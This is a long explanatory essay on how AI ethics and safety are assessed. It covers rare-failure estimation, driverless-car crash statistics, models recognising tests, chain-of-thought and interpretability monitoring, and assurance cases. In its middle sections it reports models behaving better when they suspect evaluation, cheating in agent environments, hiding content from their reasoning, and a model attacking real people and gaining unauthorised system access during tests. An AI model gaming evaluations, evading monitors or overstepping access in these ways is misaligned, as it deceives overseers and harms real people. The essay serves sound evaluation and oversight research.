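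*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a model decides first and argues afterwards. A second model reads the reasoning about a personal conflict, skips the opening summary, and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third of the analysis, before any discussion of the other side. An early verdict is suggestive at best, since a judge may also state the conclusion in the first paragraph of a ruling after weeks of considering both sides.

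*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) identifies four abilities involved in moral reasoning and finds that even some smaller models do well on them under better elicitation, meaning conditions that bring out more of what a model can do. This finding is a fair reply to the claim that models lack the ability to reason morally, but it is weaker evidence that a model meets an ethical requirement, because ordinary users don't choose their prompts to bring out its best reasoning.

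These tests mostly measure whether a model gives acceptable reasons, which is more informative than whether it gives acceptable verdicts, but they don't establish that the reasons determine the verdict. A tester could check this more directly by changing the facts. Suppose a model advises a user not to report a colleague who padded an expense claim, and gives the colleague's poverty as its reason. The tester then changes the case so that the colleague is rich. If the model gives the same advice for a different reason, poverty probably didn't determine the original advice.

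How much a model's reasons matter as evidence depends on the requirement. A regulator checking that a chatbot doesn't claim to be human needs to know only what it tells users. But if a model must give sound advice on whatever dilemma people bring to it, tests can cover only a tiny share of the dilemmas, and the model's reasons are some of the best available evidence about how it will handle the rest.

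### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate small failure rates without millions of trials. All of them make failures more common in the sample and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

One approach divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method scores each output by how close it comes to the failure, and raises the required score in stages. If 1% of outputs reach the first level, 1% of those reach the second, and so on for four levels, the estimate is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, although each stage needs only a few thousand samples. The paper also proposes a scoring rule for comparing such estimates. The rule can penalise errors in one direction more heavily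 than in the other.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to answers that the model is still writing. The method pauses partway, uses the model's internal activity to predict which partial answers are most likely to end in the failure, and spends more of the sampling budget on continuing those. Such a method has to adjust the weights so that the extra sampling doesn't bias the estimate. If it continues one partial answer in ten ways, each continuation counts for a tenth as much.

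A third approach, called importance sampling, samples from an altered model that fails more often and weights each failure to correct for the difference. If the altered model produces a certain bad answer once in 100 tries and the original would produce it once in a million, each occurrence gets a weight of one ten-thousandth. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested such estimates on tasks that included writing secure code, where failures can take several forms. The estimates fell far below the true count when the altered model rarely produced the forms that the original was prone to. Sometimes they were far above it because a rare failure appeared once and received a very large weight.

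The researchers could spot those errors because every failure in their comparison occurred at least five times, which was enough to count directly. For a rate of one in a billion, nobody has a direct count to compare with the estimate. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the assumed mix of prompts. Someone trying to make a chatbot misbehave doesn't choose prompts at random, and a failure that occurs once in 100 million ordinary conversations might occur in every conversation with a person who has found the right wording. These methods are therefore useful for finding out that a failure is more common than a developer thought, but a very low estimate deserves less trust.

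### How many miles show that a car is safe

Driverless cars have the best public records of any AI system whose failures injure people. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

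That figure is a minimum because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The corresponding figures for injuries, which are more common, are 3.9 million miles without an injury and 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars are safe by test-driving them before release.

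Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Relatively few miles were enough for this estimate because injury crashes are fairly common and the difference between the two rates is large.

That figure depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's 0.67 is only slightly lower than the 0.77 reported injuries per million miles in Kalra and Paddock's national data, but the two numbers measure different things. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because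 dense areas have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix.

Waymo also raises the human benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The comparison group is everyone who drives in those places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right group for judging whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer than they are now, but not whether they drive as safely as a sober, attentive person, which is what someone might expect of a professional driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

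The injury figure includes harm to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. It would not include a case where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it. The numbers are much smaller for more severe outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3, compared with 58 expected under the human benchmark. It does not report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

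In three places, Waymo reported no crashes involving a serious injury or death. Because it drove a different number of miles in each, the rule of three gives a different upper limit on the rate of such crashes. The rates below are per million miles.

| Area | Million miles driven | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
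| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The perfect record in Los Angeles is strong evidence of an improvement, while the one in Atlanta is compatible with a rate higher than that of human drivers. Austin is borderline. Waymo's own confidence intervals allow for error in both directions, and an interval calculated that way would put Austin's upper limit at about 0.18, just above the benchmark.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, broadly supports Waymo's claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones, and reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human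 rate, though the sample was small. The study still relied on Waymo for the number of driverless miles.

### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo's evidence comes from public roads. By the time it could publish these results, its cars had been in roughly 180 crashes with injuries, a rate of 0.67 per million miles. If the cars had been worse than human drivers, the same method would have shown it through a higher count of injured people. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and says it decides whether to release new software on other grounds.

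Those other grounds affect what the mileage can prove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock for treating the miles as the only thing anyone knows about a car. Suppose a car is either sound, with practically no fatal crashes, or flawed, with the human rate of fatal crashes. A flawed car would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If engineers had put the probability of a flaw at 50% beforehand, the clean record would reduce it to about 5%. If they had good reason to start at 1%, it would fall to 0.05%, but if they had started at 90%, it would still be 31%.

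This suggests releasing a system in stages, as in the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommend. Evidence from before release justifies exposing a few people to the system, and the record from that stage helps decide whether to expose more. However, the software often changes before any one version has driven enough miles to be judged. Waymo's figures combine all of its releases, so they don't show whether the latest one is better or worse than the average.

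Monitoring can detect a bad release, but not immediately. At Waymo's usual rate, ten million miles would produce about seven crashes with injuries. If the company investigated whenever it counted twelve or more over that distance, chance alone would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time. If a new release doubled the crash rate, the company would notice within ten million miles only about 69% of the time, and there would be about seven additional crashes with injuries over that distance.

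Monitoring also needs a record of how much people use a system. American regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so the IIHS researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. Axios reports in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) that there is "no common yardstick" for comparing the companies' claims. The crash reports themselves took a lot of work to use. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), the paper behind the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of every crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

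Some ethical violations are harder to notice than crashes. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out, and a user who believes that a chatbot is human has no reason to complain. Somebody has to search the records to find such violations. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and lies about being human in one in a million of them, a reviewer who reads 3,000 at random will almost certainly find no lies. An automated filter could read every conversation, but even if it caught all 1,000 violations and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other conversations, it would produce about a million false alarms a day. Reviewers would have to read roughly 1,000 flagged conversations to find each real violation.

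## Models that recognise tests, and evidence from inside the model

Records of real use become available only after a system has had the chance to do harm, so developers and regulators want tests that predict how it will behave. These predictions assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness or test recognition. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score may not predict how it will behave in real use.

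### Why running more tests doesn't help

Suppose the customer-service chatbot from earlier, which must never claim to be human, always obeys that rule in conversations it classifies as tests but breaks it in 1% of those it classifies as real. Suppose also that it recognises 95% of the developer's tests. In 1,000 test conversations, it could break the rule only in the 50 it fails to recognise, and there is a 61% chance that it breaks the rule in none of them. The developer would then use the rule of three to report an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of violations, while the rate for real users would be 1%.

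With 100,000 tests, the developer would find about 50 violations and report a rate of 0.05% with a narrow margin of error. A larger sample reduces only sampling error, so the reported rate would still be a twentieth of the rate in use.

If the tests otherwise resemble real use, the size of the gap is

rate in use − rate in tests = (a − b) × (u − t)

Here a is the share of tests that the model identifies as tests, and b is the share of real conversations that it wrongly identifies as tests. The violation rate is u when the model identifies the situation as real and t when it identifies it as a test. For the chatbot, the gap is (0.95 − 0) × (1% − 0), or 0.95 percentage points. The gap is zero if the model identifies real conversations as tests as often as it does actual tests, or if its violation rate is the same in both cases. Most published figures relate to a. The difference between u and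 t affects the gap just as much, but far fewer studies measure it.

### How often models suspect a test

An early study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported that the leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

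The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

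The 96% can include cases where the model raised the possibility of a test and then dismissed it, so it is not a recognition rate. It also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. A comment under the LessWrong post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that errors from software tools seem to arouse suspicion in both real and simulated use, and that suspicion was more common in real use than in simulations without the tools. So b is not zero, and a model that is always suspicious might be easier to test than one that is suspicious only during tests.

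A drop in how often models mention being tested is also hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may just mention them less often.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Researchers can study this by changing what a model believes about its situation. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark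 of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A model might treat a warning as an obstacle meant to test its persistence, and continue. Test recognition can therefore produce false fails as well as false passes, and evaluators cannot correct for it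 without knowing what objective the model infers.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Newer models behaved better, but their improved score could be due to either better training or awareness of the evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic's disagreement over the cause.

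A bad result is harder to explain away. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its justifications were invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

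Models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If a model follows a rule only when it believes the people involved are real, the rule won't protect real people whom the model believes are simulated.

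### Changing only the user's identity

*User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, describes an experiment that kept the task fixed and varied who the user appeared to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Claude a name, email address and professional background for the user. The 280 identities fell into four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans as a baseline.

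For each identity, Claude worked through 100 items in each of four tasks. It said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would really do so, estimated its chances of solving very hard questions, graded answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, its confidence in solving the hard questions fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 out of 10. It refused requests outright about as often as before. The shifts in confidence and grades were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be too small to matter in practice.

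A few identities produced larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist, Claude's suspicion was 14 points above the baseline. The most extreme of 280 results will partly reflect luck, so the researchers tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. It lowered stated confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was significant in 16. When they tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell's produced the 45th-largest shift.

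None of this shows that Claude thought it was being tested, and a model might have ordinary reasons to be more careful with an expert. Two of the tasks also record the model's predictions about its own behaviour, which may differ from what it does. But the finding matters for test design because testers usually fill their scenarios with invented people and companies, and such tests will miss any behaviour that depends on a real name.

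### Silence is weak evidence

Claude rarely mentioned the evaluation or the user's identity in its reasoning. A second model, acting as judge, found references to an evaluation in 1.5% of 14,066 trials and to the user's identity in 0.84%. For the Claude Sonnet models in the main experiment, the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning. In the comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

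A model can also voice suspicion that it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that inserting or deleting sentences about being in a test had little effect on what open-weight models did. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* summarises Jonnalagadda's own experiments, which covered about 32,000 runs. In them, the way a prompt framed the situation predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any awareness the model voiced.

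An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test. In one audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts with no such mention, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to show how the model would behave outside an audit.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal reasons that don't appear in the output. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant and writes in its chain of thought that people from the applicant's suburb rarely stay long in a job, an auditor can see a reason that a table of selection rates wouldn't show. Reading the reasoning also helps monitors catch misbehaving agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that access to the reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52%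 to 80%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that an outsider can read from reasoning that is faithful in this sense, and concludes that current evidence does not show that models' reasoning is faithful. Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning either, because some developers release only summaries.

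Models also need to write less than they used to when solving problems. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working, expressing difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved roughly 40-minute problems, while no model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes. A recruiter usually takes less than 40 minutes to judge a job application. Mathematics is a different kind of task, but it would be unwise to assume that a model must write out its reasoning to reject an applicant.

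AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do this unprompted. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The developers broadly agree. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" with GPT-6 Astra and Google as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor, although Google adds that the model's reasoning is still legible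 and informative. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### When training acts on the evidence

A model's written reasoning can lose its value as evidence if training acts on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case from Anthropic in which training put pressure on a model's reasoning traces and warns that this could make the traces less useful to monitors.

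Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before this training, the model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in 180 of those. After training, it still takes 200 shortcuts but mentions only 120. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by a third.

If the model never mentions a shortcut that it didn't take, its reasoning is clean on 820 tasks before the training, and it took a shortcut on 20 of them, or about 2%. After the training, its reasoning is clean on 880 tasks, and it took a shortcut on 80 of them, or about 9%. Clean reasoning would look the same to an auditor before and after, but it would be much weaker evidence after the training that the model took no shortcut.

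The same thing can happen to other kinds of evidence. When training penalises a sign of a violation, a model can lower the penalty by no longer committing the violation or by no longer showing the sign. If the second is easier, the sign stops being informative. Selection can have the same effect without a training penalty. A developer that builds twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best test score has selected partly for good behaviour and partly for whatever makes that test miss bad behaviour.

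An assessor therefore needs to know both what a piece of evidence shows and how the developer used it during development. A measure that the developer did not use in training or selection deserves more weight than one whose score the developer spent months improving.

### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look at the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. This could help most with requirements about honesty. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't have a refund, an output test shows that the statement is false, but not whether the model was mistaken or deceptive. Signs that the model represented the refund as available would be evidence of deception.

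One of Anthropic's tools for this, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables across positions in the text, but some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the internal activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings, which lets it recover the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Researchers can check such a reading on a problem whose steps they know, but it is much harder to check a reading of whether a model meant to deceive somebody.

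A reading also doesn't show that the model used the concept. A hiring tool might represent an applicant's sex internally because sex affects the grammar of a reference letter, but ignore it in the decision. To find out, researchers would have to alter that representation and see whether the decision changes.

To study test recognition, Anthropic has an investigator with access to internal readouts review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.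 The objection is strong, because a model that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test could get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms inside models completely. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Translating internal activity into text has proved more tractable than explaining the mechanisms completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier,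 as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Regulators should hesitate to accept an internal reading that shows no problem as proof, because the people who build the tools wouldn't rely on it alone.

### Competing answers

More realistic tests would give models fewer clues that they are being tested, but realism can require giving them access to the outside world. UK AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools that an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happen. These changes make the tests safer but may also make them easier for models to recognise.

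Developers can instead draw their tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes users' conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and uses them to simulate the release of a new one. The prompts look realistic because real users wrote them, but they wrote them for an older model and may ask a more capable one for new things. Agents are harder to test this way because developers must also simulate the files and websites that the agents act on, and a poor simulation reveals that it is a test.

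Internal measurement could in principle show which tests a model recognised, so that an assessor could give more weight to the others. But if the measurement misses some cases, the tests counted as unrecognised will include some that the model recognised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. And if a developer trained a model until the measurements showed no suspicion of being tested, the training might have removed only the signs of that suspicion.

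Developers could also accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage. If this worked, u would equal t and recognition would do no harm. Testers can look for failures by adding and removing clues, as peralice did, but they can vary only the clues they think of.

OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production, using the comparison that Hsu and Arnesen developed. This is the most direct way to address the question, and it would let a regulator discount a developer's test results by the size of past gaps. But it works only for violations that somebody can detect in production, and the gap for one model may be a poor predictor of the gap for the next, as the two versions of Claude Fable suggest.

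## Assurance cases: combining evidence into one argument

An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system meets a requirement in a particular use. If the requirement is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The evidence is combined because no single kind described so far can settle whether a system meets an ethical requirement. A proof depends on its specification, a test covers only cases like those in the sample, and an interpretation of a model's internal activity may be wrong.

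### The parts of a case

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses a common way of diagramming these arguments that engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram has one main claim at the top, sub-claims below it, and references to evidence, such as test reports, below those. Notes on context define the main claim's terms and state which system it covers and where people will use that system. The diagram also includes explanations of why each level supports the one above.

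Explanations of why evidence supports a claim are easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting them. Readers can check that such evidence exists, but they can't tell why it was considered sufficient.

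An assurance case supports its top claim without proving it, so a new fact can overturn it. Engineers call a doubt that could do this a defeater.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator must argue that its plant meets that goal, which puts the burden of proof on the people who know the plant best.

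### A case for a triage chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants to offer a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to come in at once, book an appointment or stay at home. The chatbot must treat patient groups fairly. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) use a similar triage tool as their example and point out that "this tool is fair" is too vague to argue for. The claim has to name the technology, the setting and the kind of fairness.

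The hospital's top claim could be that the share of emergencies the chatbot misses differs by no more than two percentage points between groups of adult users in the hospital's area. The notes on context would list the groups and define an emergency. The case might rest on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missed emergencies are the right thing to compare | Records of consultations with patients and clinicians | Nobody consulted patients who speak little English |
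| 2. The test cases resemble the people who will use the chatbot | A comparison with local population figures | The cases come from clinics that one group struggles to reach |
| 3. The chatbot meets the two-point limit on those cases | Test results for each group | The diagnoses used to mark the test are biased |
| 4. The chatbot learns the same facts from real patients as the test cases contain | A pilot in which nurses interview the same patients | Everyone in the pilot was fluent in English |
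| 5. The hospital would notice and correct a gap that opened later | Monthly checks against hospital diagnoses | Patients wrongly told to stay at home rarely appear in the records |

The defeater for the third sub-claim could be hard to spot. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test cases had emergencies, but clinicians recognised only 800 of the women's and 900 of the men's. The chatbot learned from similar records, so it catches 95% of the emergencies that clinicians recognised and none of the others. The test report would show 95% for both sexes, but the chatbot would catch 760 of the women's emergencies and 855 of the men's, a gap of 9.5 percentage points.

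Writing the assurance case might reveal this, though running more tests on the same records wouldn't. The hospital has to explain why the test results show fairness, and that explanation depends on the diagnoses being right. A reviewer who sees that assumption written down can ask who made the diagnoses.

### From safety to ethics

Burr and Leslie want to extend assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. They object that audits and similar checks "show up on the scene a moment too late", after a team has made the important decisions. In their method, a team reflects on its ethical goals, acts on them at each stage of the project, and uses records of those actions to justify its claims. For instance, the team might ask clinicians and social care workers whether its data leave out people with poor access to health care.

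This could catch the problem with the second sub-claim before anyone trains a model. But it also makes weak evidence easy to produce. A record that the team consulted a panel is weak evidence unless it includes what the panel said and what the team changed.

Porter and colleagues make a more ambitious top claim, that using a system is ethically acceptable. They define this as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Three supporting arguments cover benefits, unjustified harm and limits on people's autonomy. Each produces a table of how the system affects each group, and a further argument about justice is based on the three tables taken together. A principle of transparency supports all four arguments.

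In their example of driverless taxis in a city centre, pedestrians must not bear risks without any benefit, and human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs must get some benefit or meaningful compensation. If the developers can't prevent these outcomes by changing the design or the way people use it, their working assumption is that the service should not go ahead. Specialists and people from the affected groups then negotiate over what remains.

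A single fairness criterion would miss some of these problems. For example, the triage chatbot might miss emergencies equally often in every group while the hospital kept all the savings and patients bore all the risk. But Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure harms such as lost privacy and how much of them is tolerable. They also warn against letting the parties with "the deepest pockets" dominate the negotiation. People still have to make these political choices themselves, though the pattern lets them record and dispute them.

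*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts a method that safety engineers use to trace accidents back to their causes. It starts with an ethical loss, such as users not getting an explanation they can understand. It then lists the actions that could lead to that loss, the possible causes of each action, and requirements that would prevent them. One such action is giving a wrong explanation, and a possible cause is that the system used unsuitable data. A resulting requirement is that the system display how faithful its explanations are, meaning how well they reflect what determined the output.

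A system could meet that requirement by displaying a very low score. Zhou and Chen add a rule that the system must produce a new explanation if users are dissatisfied with the faithfulness of the first, but a user may be satisfied with a plausible explanation that is wrong. They apply the method to an AI system that shortlists job applicants. One case study can't show whether the method finds problems that an ordinary bias audit would miss.

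### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause the harm, that the developer's controls prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

Anthropic has published several reports that resemble safety cases. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report has eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. The seventh is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things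 could go wrong.

Outside reviewers have tended to accept the conclusions while finding fault with the arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the problems with this evidence:

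- The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous answer was compatible with a risk of 49%.
- Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't contact those whose answers implied less risk.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.
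- AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) also reviewed a separate report on sabotage by the same model. It again agreed with the conclusion but found several sub-claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model for the first time.

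The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report and contains a sharper disagreement. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The August report also disclosed that these filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A lapse like this would defeat many safety cases, because a developer could test a filter thoroughly and report its accuracy correctly without checking that it was switched on.

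### How doubts combine

If the hospital is 95% confident in each of its five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them, its overall confidence is much lower than 95%. When the sub-claims are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The 77% chance that the whole argument holds is just above the 75% that commentators often attach to clear and convincing evidence. To reach 95%, the hospital would need about 99% confidence in each sub-claim. The chance that the chatbot is fair could be higher than 77%, since it might be fair even if, say, the test cases were unrepresentative.

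Barrett and colleagues calculated the probability of one claim in a cybersecurity case, that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven judgements. They gave each an illustrative probability of 60% to 90%, and multiplying these gives about 17%. For the claim to reach 95%, each judgement would need a probability of about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely difficult to achieve.

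They also tried a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. For the triage case, five doubts of 5% make 25%, which leaves 75%. This is the lowest figure that five sub-claims at 95% can produce, and it is exact only if no two of them could be false together. (The paper gives the condition as independence, but independent doubts sometimes overlap.)

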